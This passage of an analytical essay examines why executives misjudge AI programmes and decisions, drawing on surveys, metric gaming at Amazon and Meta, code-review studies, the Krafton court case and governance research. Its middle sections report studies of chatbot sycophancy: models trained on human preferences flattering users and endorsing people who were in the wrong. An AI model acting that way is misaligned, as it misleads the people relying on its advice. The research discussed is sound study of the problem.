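| 10–999 employees | 73 | 61 | 12 |
| 1,000 or more | 78 | 55 | 23 |

On this estimate, workers at large organisations think AI is going worse than workers at small ones do, while executives at large organisations think it is going better than executives at small ones do. The workers' disappointment could be filtered out before it reaches the executives. But large organisations probably also start more AI projects, which executives hear about, while a worker there may know only one department.

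Some executives also seem to overestimate how much they know about their staff's use of AI. In the same survey, 61% of executives said leadership had full visibility into how teams used AI, but only 36% of workers agreed. Yet 72% of executives also said staff used AI tools that the organisation hadn't formally approved, so at least 33% of executives must have said both. It is hard to believe that a third of executives know about every unapproved tool and tolerate it.

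### Do executives have a decision to defend?

Executives who chose an AI system may want to believe it works because its failure would reflect badly on them. None of these surveys tests this explanation, because none separates executives who chose the system from those who inherited it.

The central-bank survey gives some evidence against the idea that executives rate AI highly to defend their choice to adopt it. About 69% of the firms used AI, so many of the executives had a choice to defend, but nine in ten still reported no effect on productivity. Their optimism about the next three years could defend a choice that hasn't raised productivity yet, since nobody can check the forecast for some time. The optimism could also be reasonable. The share of British firms using AI rose from 61% to 71% during 2025, and Yotzov and colleagues show that these executives' past forecasts of sales and employment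 tended to match what happened.

Employees who fear losing their jobs to AI or automation have a reason not to say how much time AI saves them. Kemp reports that 23% of employees at organisations that have adopted AI think AI or automation is at least somewhat likely to eliminate their job within five years.

### Staff who run up the numbers

Executives also judge AI by the figures on their dashboards. In 2026 several technology companies counted how many tokens their employees used. Tokens are the small pieces of text that AI models process, so the count measures how much employees use AI but not whether they achieve anything worthwhile with it.

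Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week and tracked token use on internal leaderboards, according to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*. Employees told the *Financial Times* that some colleagues were running an in-house AI tool on unnecessary tasks to raise their totals, and one described "so much pressure to use these tools". TechFinitive's *Amazon employees automate busywork to pretend they're using AI* notes that there was no suggestion Amazon used the figures in performance reviews, but another employee said managers were looking at them.

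Meta had a similar dashboard that ranked about 85,000 employees. Its top user consumed 281 billion tokens in a month, according to *Don't Lose the Plot* in People Managing People, a human resources trade publication. The companies soon scrapped the tracking, Fortune (2026) reported, and Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president at Amazon, told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI."

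These reports rely on a few anonymous employees, so they don't show how common the practice was. An executive couldn't have told from the dashboard either. If useful work raises the token count by 10% and pointless work raises it by another 40%, the dashboard shows the same 50% increase as it would if all the extra work were useful.

### A target that staff met honestly

People don't always game a target. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' productivity within a year, as measured by pull requests. These are proposed changes to a program's code that colleagues can review before they go in. The researchers examined 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers.

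By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the figure for early 2025. The median pull request had also grown, from 35 to 61 lines, which suggests that developers weren't splitting their work into smaller pieces. New features and bug fixes had increased faster than pull requests overall, and extra working days accounted for at most a fifth of the gain.

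Even so, an executive who credited AI with all of the 2.09 would overrate it. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and allowed for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at April 2026 levels of use. Developers chose when to start and how much to use it, so the true effect is uncertain. Using two other statistical methods, the researchers estimated an average effect of only 14–18%, though they think those methods understate a gain that grows with use.

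The target also left out what happened to code review:

| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a human reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |
| Monthly spending on Claude Code, the main AI tool, per developer | $42 (July 2025) | $856 |

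The number of pull requests without human review grew faster than their share of the total, because the company's total number of pull requests had also risen 3.1 times. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, about 11 had no human review. By April 2026, there were 310 for every 100 in early 2025, and about 99 of the 310 had no human review, roughly nine times as many.

This may not have done any harm. Developers didn't undo a larger share of their changes, and AI tools may catch many faults that a tired colleague would miss. But He and colleagues note that their measures could miss defects and code that is hard to maintain. A developer who spends all day approving changes she hasn't had time to read might rate the company's AI programme lower than the officer who set the target, and both ratings could be accurate.

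Managers' pull requests rose by an estimated 86% after they adopted AI, the largest increase of any group, compared with 27% for the most junior group of engineers. Many of the managers had probably written little code before, so even a small increase would be a large percentage. The result still fits the idea that people in charge get an unusually good impression of AI from their own work.

### More code, few more products

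A leader's impression of AI also depends on how close to the customer she measures its effects. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with someone who had been similarly active a year earlier, and estimated the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

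| What someone counts | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% but releases by 30%, so the gain looks larger to someone who counts commits. Customers may notice even less. The researchers also found more new apps in four app marketplaces, but no increase in how much people used them in their first three months. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them.

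Demirer and colleagues think that work piles up at the stages that still need people, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25, which means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. In a simplified version with a single stage, where code c and human effort h count equally and both start at 1, output is

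((c⁻³ + h⁻³) / 2)^(−1/3).

If c rises to 2.8 and h stays at 1, output rises to 1.24, and even unlimited code can't raise it above 1.26. The paper's own model has several stages, and AI helps with some of the later ones, but the lesson is similar. Another large increase in code-writing would produce a big gain on the first dashboard but very little on the last.

The study doesn't cover most of the software that companies write for their own use, and programming may not resemble other work. For the insurer, a letter drafted by the AI assistant might correspond to a commit, and a settled claim to a release. If the chief executive hears only about the letters, she will think the assistant is very successful.

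### A bank that counted calls

Commonwealth Bank of Australia based a staffing decision on such a measure. In July 2025 it told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 roles, including 45 customer service jobs that it planned to replace with an AI voice bot, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. The bank claimed that the bot, which sorted incoming calls, had reduced them by 2,000 a week, Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure* reports.

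But the staff's union said that call volumes were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and had told team leaders to answer phones. The union called the bank's account an "outright lie" and took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, according to National Technology News' *CommBank reverses plans to replace call centre roles with AI*.

In August the bank backed down and let the 45 employees keep their jobs, move elsewhere in the bank or leave voluntarily. It admitted to HRD, in *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*, that its initial assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". The bank apologised and said it should have been more thorough, but didn't say which considerations it had missed. People Matters reports that the bank was also reviewing how it assesses operational data and how it communicates with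 staff when technology affects their jobs.

The bank and the union could both have been right about the calls. If customers made 3,000 more calls a week and the bot handled 2,000, staff would still have had 1,000 more to answer than before. The bank would then have needed more people, even though the bot helped.

A reduction of 2,000 calls also looks too small to justify the cuts by itself. If the 45 employees worked 38 hours a week, they supplied 1,710 hours, so removing each call would have had to save about 51 minutes of work. Cyber Daily's *CBA rolls back AI-related job cuts following union and worker backlash* (2025) quotes the bank as saying that the bot automated simple queries, which presumably take much less time than that. The bank may have expected other savings, such as shorter calls once the bot had sorted them, or some of the jobs may have been part-time. But someone should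 have asked for the hours saved as well as the number of calls.

Someone at the bank must have known about the overtime, because it was offered to staff. Public accounts don't show whether that person told the executives who approved the cuts, or whether the executives heard and preferred the bot's figures. The staff's information got a proper hearing only after the union, which didn't depend on the bank's managers, took up the case. The union wasn't neutral, since it had members' jobs to protect, but the bank's admission shows that the people answering the phones were right that the bank still needed them. The admission doesn't prove that anyone lied.

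### How much of the gap is distorted feedback?

Distorted feedback explains little or none of the gap in Section's survey, because respondents were reporting their own time. It could explain more of the gap in Asana's, which is about 12 points at smaller organisations, where there tend to be fewer layers of management, and 23 points at large ones. If distorted feedback caused all of that 11-point difference, it would account for nearly half the gap at large organisations. The true share could be lower, because large organisations differ in other ways, or higher, because a company of 900 people also has layers of management.

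Badly chosen measures probably matter at least as much. When Yotzov and colleagues asked executives about sales per employee, which comes from company accounts and which staff can't raise by running pointless tasks, their enthusiasm about the past largely disappeared. These were different executives from Asana's, so the comparison is only suggestive. When staff inflate token counts, the measure is itself distorted feedback, but a leader can also be misled by accurate figures if she counts commits instead of releases.

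To find out which cause applies, the insurer could ask claims handlers, their managers and the executives to estimate privately how many minutes the AI assistant saves per claim, and then time a sample of claims with and without it. If managers are filtering what they report upwards, the estimates should rise at each level. If executives are generalising from their own work, the executives who use AI most should give the highest estimates. If everyone above the handlers gives roughly the figure on the dashboard, the company should first check whether that figure is accurate.

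## What happens when the executive's adviser is a chatbot?

Timing a sample of claims could take the insurer weeks. In the meantime, its chief executive can describe the AI programme to a chatbot and get an opinion in seconds, without anyone at the company learning that she has doubts. The chatbot has no promotion to gain by pleasing her, but the way its developer trained it may still lead it to tell her what she wants to hear.

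### How training can reward agreement

Developers commonly show people two answers to the same question, ask which is better, and train the model to produce answers like the preferred ones. Suppose two answers are equally useful but one flatters the user, and people choose the flattering one 55% of the time. A model trained purely to win such comparisons would learn to flatter every time, because the flattering answer is always more likely to be chosen. Developers limit how far this training can change a model, so the result is usually less extreme. Those limits failed in a GPT-4o update that OpenAI had trained partly on users' ratings and later withdrew.

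### Disputes in which the user was wrong

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, endorsed what users had done. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was at fault. The researchers chose only posts in which readers had judged the author to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the author in 51% of them.

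The paper's best-known figure, that models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, is easy to misread. On general requests for advice, humans endorsed the user 39% of the time, and the paper reports the models' rate as 48% higher. That seems to mean percentage points, which would put the models at about 87%. But this rate counts only answers that clearly approved or disapproved, which a typical model gave to about 885 of the 3,027 requests.

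A chatbot's approval is therefore weak evidence. Suppose an executive has a 50% chance of being right in a dispute with her head of safety, and a chatbot endorses her 90% of the time when she is right and 51% of the time when she is wrong. Its endorsement raises the chance that she is right only to about 64%, while its disapproval lowers that chance to about 17%. As with the enthusiastic adviser in the cheap-talk example, she learns more from disapproval than from approval.

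Cheng and colleagues then tested how such approval affects people. They asked 800 Americans to recall a real quarrel and discuss it for eight turns with a chatbot that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the endorsing chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right than those who talked to the disapproving one, and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in two further experiments, in which 1,605 people imagined being in the wrong in a dispute and read a single reply.

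In one of these studies, researchers told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI system. Participants who were told it came from an AI trusted it less, but its approval influenced them just as much. An executive who reminds herself that she is only talking to a chatbot may therefore be no less influenced by its approval.

The experiments had no neutral chatbot for comparison, because people often took neutral replies as approval. We therefore can't tell how much of the difference came from flattery making people surer of themselves and how much from criticism making them less sure. The researchers also chose fairly minor personal conflicts and measured people's intentions after one conversation.

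### A flattering chatbot can still moderate decisions

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) gives a reason to worry less about chatbot sycophancy. In this experiment, 1,500 people each completed ten of 30 decision problems that economists and other social scientists often study. The researchers recorded which way each person was leaning, then randomly assigned them to an ordinary chatbot, a chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic, or no chatbot. Talking to the ordinary chatbot made people's choices less polarised on average, even though its answers were measurably sycophantic.

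A chatbot might praise a user's reasoning and then list three drawbacks she hadn't considered, so counting its compliments doesn't measure its effect on her decision. The two sets of results are also compatible. Cheng and colleagues chose disputes in which people's opinion of themselves was at stake, and compared two extreme chatbots. An executive's question about how much to spend on AI may be closer to the economists' problems, while a question about whether she was right to overrule her safety team is closer to the disputes.

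### Forecasting Nvidia's share price

*Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025), a *Harvard Business Review* article, describes an experiment in which nearly 300 managers and executives forecast the share price of Nvidia, which makes the chips that many AI developers use. They first saw a chart of the recent price (Çelebi, 2025, *AI made executives worse at stock picking*). Some then discussed their forecasts with peers, while others consulted ChatGPT.

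The ChatGPT users became more optimistic and overconfident, and their new forecasts were less accurate than their original ones. Those who talked to peers became more cautious and more accurate.

The experiment is good evidence that the two kinds of advice moved people's forecasts in different directions, but weaker evidence that one kind is better. Everyone forecast Nvidia's share price, so one piece of market news could make all the optimists wrong together. If the price had jumped instead, the ChatGPT users' forecasts might have been the more accurate ones. The experiment would need to cover many companies and dates to show which kind of advice is better.

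The result may also have little to do with sycophancy, since ChatGPT could have made even pessimists more optimistic by extending the rise in the chart. *Unstable Intelligence*, an article in *Rutgers Business Review*, found a similar lean toward positive answers when ChatGPT predicted whether research hypotheses had turned out to be true. A recent version was right about 80% of the time overall, but in 2024 ChatGPT was right on only 13.6% of the hypotheses that had failed. A leader whose ideas are mostly good might not notice this weakness until she asks about a bad idea.

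### Do executives trust AI more than themselves?

In August 2026, Charter, a workplace research and media company, surveyed 5,002 American office workers who use AI at work. Peck (2026) reports in *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves*, written for Axios, that 32.8% of the 503 executives surveyed said they trusted AI more than their own judgement, compared with 34.8% of managers and 16.3% of staff who don't manage anyone. The gap between executives and managers is small enough to be chance, so the main divide is between people who manage others and people who don't.

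Brian Elliott, who co-wrote Charter's report, suggests that AI is good at executive summaries but worse at the specific problems that other staff bring to it. Executives may therefore have had better experiences with it.

The survey answers are surprising because, in experiments, people who felt powerful took less advice. Tost and colleagues think powerful people see human experts as rivals, and perhaps executives don't see a chatbot that way. But the survey asked people what they trust, and Peck points out that it didn't measure whether executives follow AI's advice on important decisions.

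### Krafton's chief executive asks ChatGPT

In a Delaware court case, one chief executive followed a chatbot's advice. His decision was not about AI, but messages and testimony show what the chatbot advised and what a senior colleague had told him. The account below draws mainly on the judge's opinion, *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* (Will, 2026).

In 2021 Krafton, a South Korean games company, bought the studio Unknown Worlds for $500 million. It promised up to $250 million more if the studio earned enough by the end of 2025. Krafton also agreed to leave control of the studio with its founders, Charlie Cleveland and Max McGuire, and its head, Ted Gill, and to dismiss them only for serious misconduct such as intentional dishonesty.

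In May 2025 Krafton's finance team forecast that releasing the studio's next game, *Subnautica 2*, in August would trigger a payment of about $192 million. Changhan Kim, Krafton's chief executive, had led the purchase of the studio. He thought the company had overpaid and feared people would see him as a "pushover".

Some Krafton executives said the game wasn't ready, but Maria Park, the head of corporate development, told Kim that it wasn't in such bad shape. On 2 June she warned him that Krafton would probably still owe the money even if it dismissed the studio's leaders for cause, and that it might face a lawsuit and damage to its reputation. Kim had also brought the legal department into the discussions, but the warning in the opinion came from Park.

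Kim then turned to ChatGPT. He told Park that it was starting to say the payment would be difficult to cancel, which suggests its earlier answers had been more hopeful. He complained to her that the contract let Krafton be "dragged around". But he kept using the chatbot, which suggested a task force and later drew up a strategy in case Krafton couldn't negotiate a deal. The court found that Krafton followed most of its recommendations.

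| ChatGPT's suggestion | What Krafton did |
|---|---|
| Set up an internal task force | Created "Project X" to negotiate a deal or take over the studio |
| Tell the public early that quality and fans' trust come first | Posted a message on the studio's websites, falsely saying that the founders were considering an invitation to lead the game's development |
| Lock down the right to publish the game | Shut the studio out of its page on Steam, the main online shop for its games |
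| Prepare material for a legal defence | Had its lawyers write to the founders with demands, and collected evidence of Cleveland's film projects |

On 1 July Krafton dismissed all three leaders. The only reason it gave was that they intended to release the game too early. After the studio's former shareholders sued, Krafton argued instead that the founders had secretly semi-retired and that all three leaders had downloaded company data. In March 2026 the court rejected these reasons as pretexts. Krafton had long known about the founders' smaller roles, and the three had copied the data to protect the studio's work and later returned it.

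The court held that Krafton had broken the contract, and it gave Gill back his job and control over the game's release. It also extended the period for earning the bonus by 258 days, to 15 September 2026, according to PC Gamer's *In a wild turn for the Subnautica 2 lawsuit*. It did not yet decide how much Krafton owed. Krafton said it disagreed with the ruling, according to Gamereactor's *Court ruling puts Ted Gill back in charge of Subnautica 2*. The two sides settled that summer. Gill stepped down again and the game's developers got larger bonuses, according to Wilson in *Krafton settles Subnautica 2 lawsuit*.

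At least one of ChatGPT's answers agreed with Park's warning, so it didn't simply flatter Kim. The trouble came when he stopped asking whether Krafton could avoid the payment and started asking how to pressure the studio. Park could have objected to the second question, or at least reminded him of her answer to the first. A leader can freely keep changing the question she asks a chatbot. If each new wording has an 80% chance of producing an unwelcome answer, and the answers are independent, five attempts have a 67% chance of producing at least one she likes.

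Richard Yoon, Krafton's head of strategy and operations, also encouraged Kim, telling him on 27 June that "it might actually be easier to just do a takeover". Kim might have done much the same without ChatGPT, though perhaps more slowly. He admitted at the trial that he had deleted some relevant chats, so outsiders can't check how he worded his questions or whether the answers contained further warnings.

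The remaining record was still damaging. Sidley's *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies*, a law firm's note on the case, warns that courts may not treat an executive's conversations with AI as confidential legal advice if no lawyer is involved. A leader who confides in a chatbot because it seems more private than a colleague may be creating evidence that an opponent could use in a lawsuit.

### Asking the chatbot to disagree

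There is still a good argument for consulting a chatbot. A chief executive can use one to get criticism of a favourite project without an employee having to risk her career by offering it. The chatbot can produce ten objections at any hour, and nobody loses face if the chief executive accepts one of them.

The experiments on quarrels give this argument some support. Cheng and colleagues' disapproving chatbot shows that developers can make a model that doesn't side with its user, and people took notice of its criticism. When writing to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who got disapproving advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who got approval.

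But people liked the critic less. They rated the endorsing replies 9–15% higher for quality and were more inclined to go back to the chatbot that gave them. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) found a similar result when people discussed topics with chatbots with different manners. They gave an objective chatbot 3.66 out of 5 for respect and a strongly sycophantic one 4.47. An ordinary chatbot's ratings didn't differ significantly from those of the sycophantic versions. An executive who switches on a critical mode may therefore soon switch it off, and the chatbot's seller has a commercial reason to make that easy.

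Criticism on request is also weak evidence that a plan is bad. If a leader tells a chatbot to criticise every plan, it might object to 95% of the good ones and 98% of the bad ones. If half the plans are bad, an objection then raises the chance that a particular plan is bad from 50% to only about 51%. The leader has to look at what each objection says. Her staff can check "the test excluded claims over $10,000", while "this could harm customers" applies to almost any plan.

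### Would it help with decisions about AI?

None of these studies asked executives to decide whether to release, adopt or halt an AI system. The Nvidia experiment comes closest, because Nvidia's share price depends heavily on demand for AI, but its participants only made a forecast and had no programme of their own to defend. The studies also do not show whether chatbots are biased in favour of AI projects or of their own developers.

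If the head of an AI developer consults her own company's model, its answer isn't independent feedback by the definition used earlier, because the staff whose work she is judging trained it. A competitor's model would avoid that problem, but she could hardly show it confidential test results.

A chatbot also can't recover information that its prompt leaves out. If four managers have reduced the engineer's four-page warning to "known issue", and the chief executive pastes their summary into a chatbot, even one that criticizes freely has only those two words about the problem. It could do better with direct access to the engineer's report and the original test logs, which would let the chief executive bypass the managers. But somebody would still have to decide which records it could search, and at most companies that would be the same managers.

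## Which ways of gathering advice have been shown to improve decisions?

A chief executive can choose who advises her and how she asks for their views. For example, she can keep senior colleagues she didn't hire, assign someone to criticise a plan, or let staff bet on whether it will succeed. Researchers have studied all of these. Some looked at company profits or forecast accuracy, while others only counted the ideas people came up with, which is much weaker evidence of better decisions.

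### Executives who joined before the boss

An executive hired under a previous chief executive owes the current one less, and has seen somebody else run the company. Landier, Sauvagnat and colleagues (2013), in *Bottom-up Corporate Governance*, tested whether large American companies do better when they have more such executives. They calculated what share of each company's best-paid executives, usually about five people, had joined after the current chief executive took office. Companies where this share was larger had lower profits, and their shareholders did worse after big acquisitions.

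The share depends partly on factors unrelated to loyalty. Someone who has run a company for 15 years will have hired most of her colleagues, and an outsider often brings in a new team. The researchers therefore estimated the expected share from facts like these, and used the difference between the actual and expected shares as their index of dependence.

In an earlier draft by Landier, Sraer and Thesmar (2006), which used data from 1992 to 2002, one standard deviation more dependence was associated with a return on assets about 1.5 percentage points lower. For a company with $10 billion in assets, that is about $150 million less operating profit a year.

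The draft also examined about 800 acquisitions worth more than $300 million each. Four years after a deal, buyers with less dependent executives had lost about 15% of their shareholders' value, after allowing for overall stock market movements, while the other buyers had lost almost 30%. A second method also showed a gap, but with the first group gaining about 0.5% a month and the second neither clearly gaining nor losing. Companies with less dependent executives made just as many acquisitions, of similar size, so they weren't simply more cautious.

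Landier and colleagues call executives "independent" if they joined the company before the current chief executive was appointed. These executives aren't fully independent in the sense used so far, because the chief executive can still dismiss them. They may also be old friends of hers if she rose through the company herself.

The study can't prove that these executives caused the better results. Bad results might drive executives away and leave the chief executive to hire replacements, but changes in the team predicted later changes in profits, not the reverse. Executives might also leave because they see trouble coming, but adjusting for recent departures made little difference. It is harder to rule out that a domineering chief executive both replaces her colleagues and overpays for acquisitions, without one causing the other.

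The data are also poor. *Essays in Corporate Finance and Competition Policy* (Sauvagnat, 2012), a thesis that includes a version of the study with data to 2009, reports that the researchers knew the starting date of only one executive in 7,022 of 14,907 yearly observations. Random errors like these usually make an effect look smaller than it is.

Nobody recorded what the executives told their bosses. The researchers theorize that executives put less effort into plans they disagree with, so the chief executive has to choose plans the executives can support. If so, independent-minded executives could improve the chief executive's decisions without offering advice.

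### Fraud, and the colleagues who might notice it

Khanna, Kim and Lu (2015), in *CEO Connectedness and Corporate Fraud*, measured dependence as the share of a company's four top executives below the chief executive who had been appointed to their posts during the chief executive's tenure. They calculated the same share for directors. An executive whom the chief executive promoted from within therefore counts as dependent in this study, but not in the one by Landier and colleagues. The sample covered 2,736 American companies from 1996 to 2006 and included 309 cases of alleged fraud in which the authorities or investors had named the chief executive.

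*CEO Connectedness and Corporate Fraud (Digest Summary)* (Long, 2015) gives the size of the effects by comparing companies where the chief executive had appointed everyone in the group with those where he or she had appointed no one.

| Group | Chance of fraud | Chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|
| Top four executives | 20% higher | 12% lower |
| Directors | 19% higher | 14% lower |

Researchers can see only discovered frauds, so they estimated the rest with a statistical model. If the figures for executives are relative changes, the number of discovered frauds would rise by only about 6% (1.20 × 0.88 = 1.056). Most of the estimated increase is therefore fraud that nobody found, and its size depends heavily on the model.

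A chief executive might also choose loyal colleagues because he is planning a fraud. To account for this, the researchers used unplanned vacancies left by the deaths of executives and directors. The link between appointments and fraud remained. Sharing a university, past employer or club with the chief executive made no clear difference.

The large accounting frauds in the sample began before the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened financial reporting, so Long doubts that the results still apply. In a summary of their work, Khanna, Kim and Lu (2014) reported that only one of the usual safeguards, an independent audit committee, helped offset the danger from dependent colleagues.

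Directors can meet the formal tests of independence and still owe their seats to the chief executive. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, found that when more of a board's members had joined under the current chief executive, poor results had less effect on whether the board dismissed him. His pay was also higher, but no more closely tied to performance.

The results of board studies often reflect how companies choose directors as well as what the directors do, a weakness that Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach describe in a survey of the field. For example, a chief executive with a brilliant record may reasonably get more say over appointments and also be harder to dismiss after one bad year.

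### Why a stricter board may know less

Although these results suggest that a company should fill its board with people who owe the chief executive nothing, Adams and Ferreira (2007) explained in *A Theory of Friendly Boards* why that can backfire. A board has to both advise and monitor the chief executive, and he controls much of the information it receives. If he tells the directors about a problem, they can give him better advice, but they can also interfere more. An independent board monitors him more closely, so he may tell it less.

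In a simplified example with invented numbers, the chief executive has a favourite project with a weakness the directors don't know about.

- If he tells them, their advice is worth 3 to him and 4 to the company.
- If they overrule him, he loses 10 and the company gains 5.
- If he has told them, the chance that they overrule him is s, which measures how strict they are. If he hasn't, it is only s/4, because they don't know enough to object.

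Telling the directors raises the chance that they overrule him from s/4 to s, so he loses 0.75s × 10 = 7.5s on average. He gains 3 from their advice, so he tells them only if 7.5s is at most 3, or s is at most 0.4. The company gains 4 + 5s if he tells them and only 5s/4 if he doesn't.

| Strictness (s) | Does he tell the board? | Gain to the company | Gain if the board learns the facts anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
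| 0.1 | Yes | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.4 | Yes, just | 6 | 6 |
| 0.8 | No | 1 | 8 |
| 1 | No | 1.25 | 9 |

The company does best with the strictest board that the chief executive will still confide in. If the board is very strict, the chief executive won't tell it about mistakes it would otherwise stop. A very lenient board gets the facts but seldom acts on them to stop a mistake.

The argument assumes that the chief executive values the board's advice and controls the information it receives. If he thought the advice worthless, he would tell even a lenient board nothing, and the company might as well have a strict one. If the directors learn the facts from someone else, as in the last column, a stricter board is always better. This might be why independent audit committees, which deal directly with the auditors, did well in the fraud study. OpenAI's directors in 2023 had few sources other than the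 chief executive.

Adams and Ferreira built a mathematical model, so they didn't show that real chief executives behave like this. But the model fits some of the evidence described earlier. Project teams that felt persecuted by auditors became more guarded, and chief executives with more independent boards turned more to their friends. The objection applies less to independent-minded executives, because a chief executive can hide much less from colleagues she works with every day than from directors she sees a few times a year.

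A company could also separate advice from oversight. Adams and Ferreira compare single boards with Germany's dual system, in which a supervisory board oversees the managers. An AI developer could similarly let its chief executive discuss half-formed worries with a group that has no power over her, while the directors get test results directly from the people who ran the tests.

### Assigned critics and real dissenters

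If everyone in a meeting agrees on a plan, the leader can tell someone to argue against it. In devil's advocacy, one person criticises the plan without having to offer a better one. In dialectical inquiry, someone also draws up a rival plan based on opposite assumptions, and the group debates the two. Experiments usually compare these methods with an "expert approach", in which people get one recommendation and no criticism of it.

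Management researcher Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of such experiments found that devil's advocacy worked better than the expert approach. Valacich and Schwenk's *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects on face-to-face and computer-mediated group decision making* summarizes more than 20 years of research as showing that both methods improve a group's performance.

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth suspected that a sincere critic would help more than one who was only playing the part. She and her colleagues tested this in an experiment published in 2001 and described in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Each participant had to decide how much compensation to award in a legal case, and read arguments that the researchers had written in advance but that seemed to come from others in her group. Two of these group members agreed with her that the award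 should be low. A third, person B, either agreed too or argued for a high award.

Some participants learned that this was B's real opinion, and others learned that the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. B made the same arguments to both groups. Afterwards, the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a devil's advocate mainly came up with more support for what they already believed, while real dissent did more to make people consider other views.

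In a second experiment that year, Nemeth and colleagues counted and graded the solutions that people proposed. They also varied whether the group knew the devil's advocate's true opinion, and whether that opinion matched the role. A real dissenter produced better results than any version of the devil's advocate. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth said that you can't properly argue with someone who is only pretending, and that a dissenter helps others think freely even when the dissenter is wrong.

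Nemeth's results are compatible with Schwenk's because Schwenk compared an assigned critic with no critic, while Nemeth compared an assigned critic with one who really disagreed. So a leader should look for somebody who really disagrees, and appoint a critic if they can't find anyone.

An executive may have trouble finding a dissenter even when one exists. The dissenter in Nemeth's experiments had no boss and no career to lose, whereas an employee with real doubts may prefer to hide them. The role of devil's advocate might give such an employee cover. Before a release, the head of an AI developer could privately ask each team who is most worried about the model, then assign that person to argue against releasing it. The others in the meeting wouldn't need to know whether the person meant it, though Nemeth's results suggest they would probably think harder if they knew the objections were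 sincere.

### Imagining that the project has failed

In a premortem, a team imagines that its plan has already failed, and each member writes down why. The psychologist Gary Klein, who developed the method, wants people to be able to raise doubts without seeming disloyal. Everyone has to explain the failure, so nobody stands out as the pessimist.

*Back to the Future*, a 1989 paper by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, measured how many reasons people gave for an event and what kind they were. Treating the event as certain seemed to matter, but pretending to look back on it made little difference by itself. Klein cited these experiments in a 2007 *Harvard Business Review* article, *Performing a Project Premortem*, when he wrote that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes, but the experiments didn't measure whether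 the reasons turned out to be correct.

A longer list is useful only if the extra items include something that matters. Suppose one team lists ten ways an AI model could fail, and another lists the same ten plus three more. If the model then fails in a way that both teams listed, or in a way that neither did, the extra three made no difference.

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) tested the premortem more directly by asking 178 people to assess a university's plan for a flu epidemic. A premortem reduced their confidence in the plan more than listing its pros and cons or simply criticising it did. The drop in confidence is an improvement if they had been overconfident, but the study didn't test whether the plan would have worked. A method that made people doubt every plan equally would have produced the same result.

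The evidence shows that premortems change what people say and how sure they feel, but not that they lead teams to make better decisions. The exercise is still worth an hour of a team's time, particularly when someone has a vague worry. In a premortem, a tester who felt that GPT-4o was slightly off would have had to write down how the launch might go wrong, and might have realized that the model flattered people.

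### Letting staff bet on the outcome

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if something happens. If a contract that pays $1 when a product launches by June sells for 60 cents, the traders as a group put the chance at about 60%. An employee who knows the launch is in trouble can profit by selling, without having to tell the boss.

Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015) studied prediction markets at Google, Ford and "Firm X", which their 2013 draft named as Koch Industries. Staff traded on questions such as how much the company would sell and when a product would launch. At all three companies, the markets were more accurate than in-house experts, with an average squared error up to 25% lower.

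A 25% smaller squared error means that the typical error shrinks by only about 13%, so a forecast that would have been off by 1,000 cars is off by about 870. A leader would get the same improvement by averaging the forecasts of two equally good experts instead of relying on one, if the experts' errors have a correlation of 0.5. A market may still be worth running if nobody knows which second expert to ask.

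Markets don't remove shared mistakes either. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) found that Google's traders were too optimistic, especially on days when the company's share price rose. New employees were more optimistic than the rest. People who sat within a few feet of one another tended to trade alike, so there were fewer independent opinions than traders. The later study found that the optimism faded as the markets got older and more experienced traders bet against it.

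Marginal Revolution's *Corporate Prediction Markets Work Well* (2015), a post on an economics blog, points out that internal prediction markets have few traders, some of whom have their own reasons to want a particular result. It was therefore not obvious beforehand that such markets would work. Even when the markets are accurate, companies don't always keep using them. Asterisk's *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* describes a mixed record at Google and many other companies.

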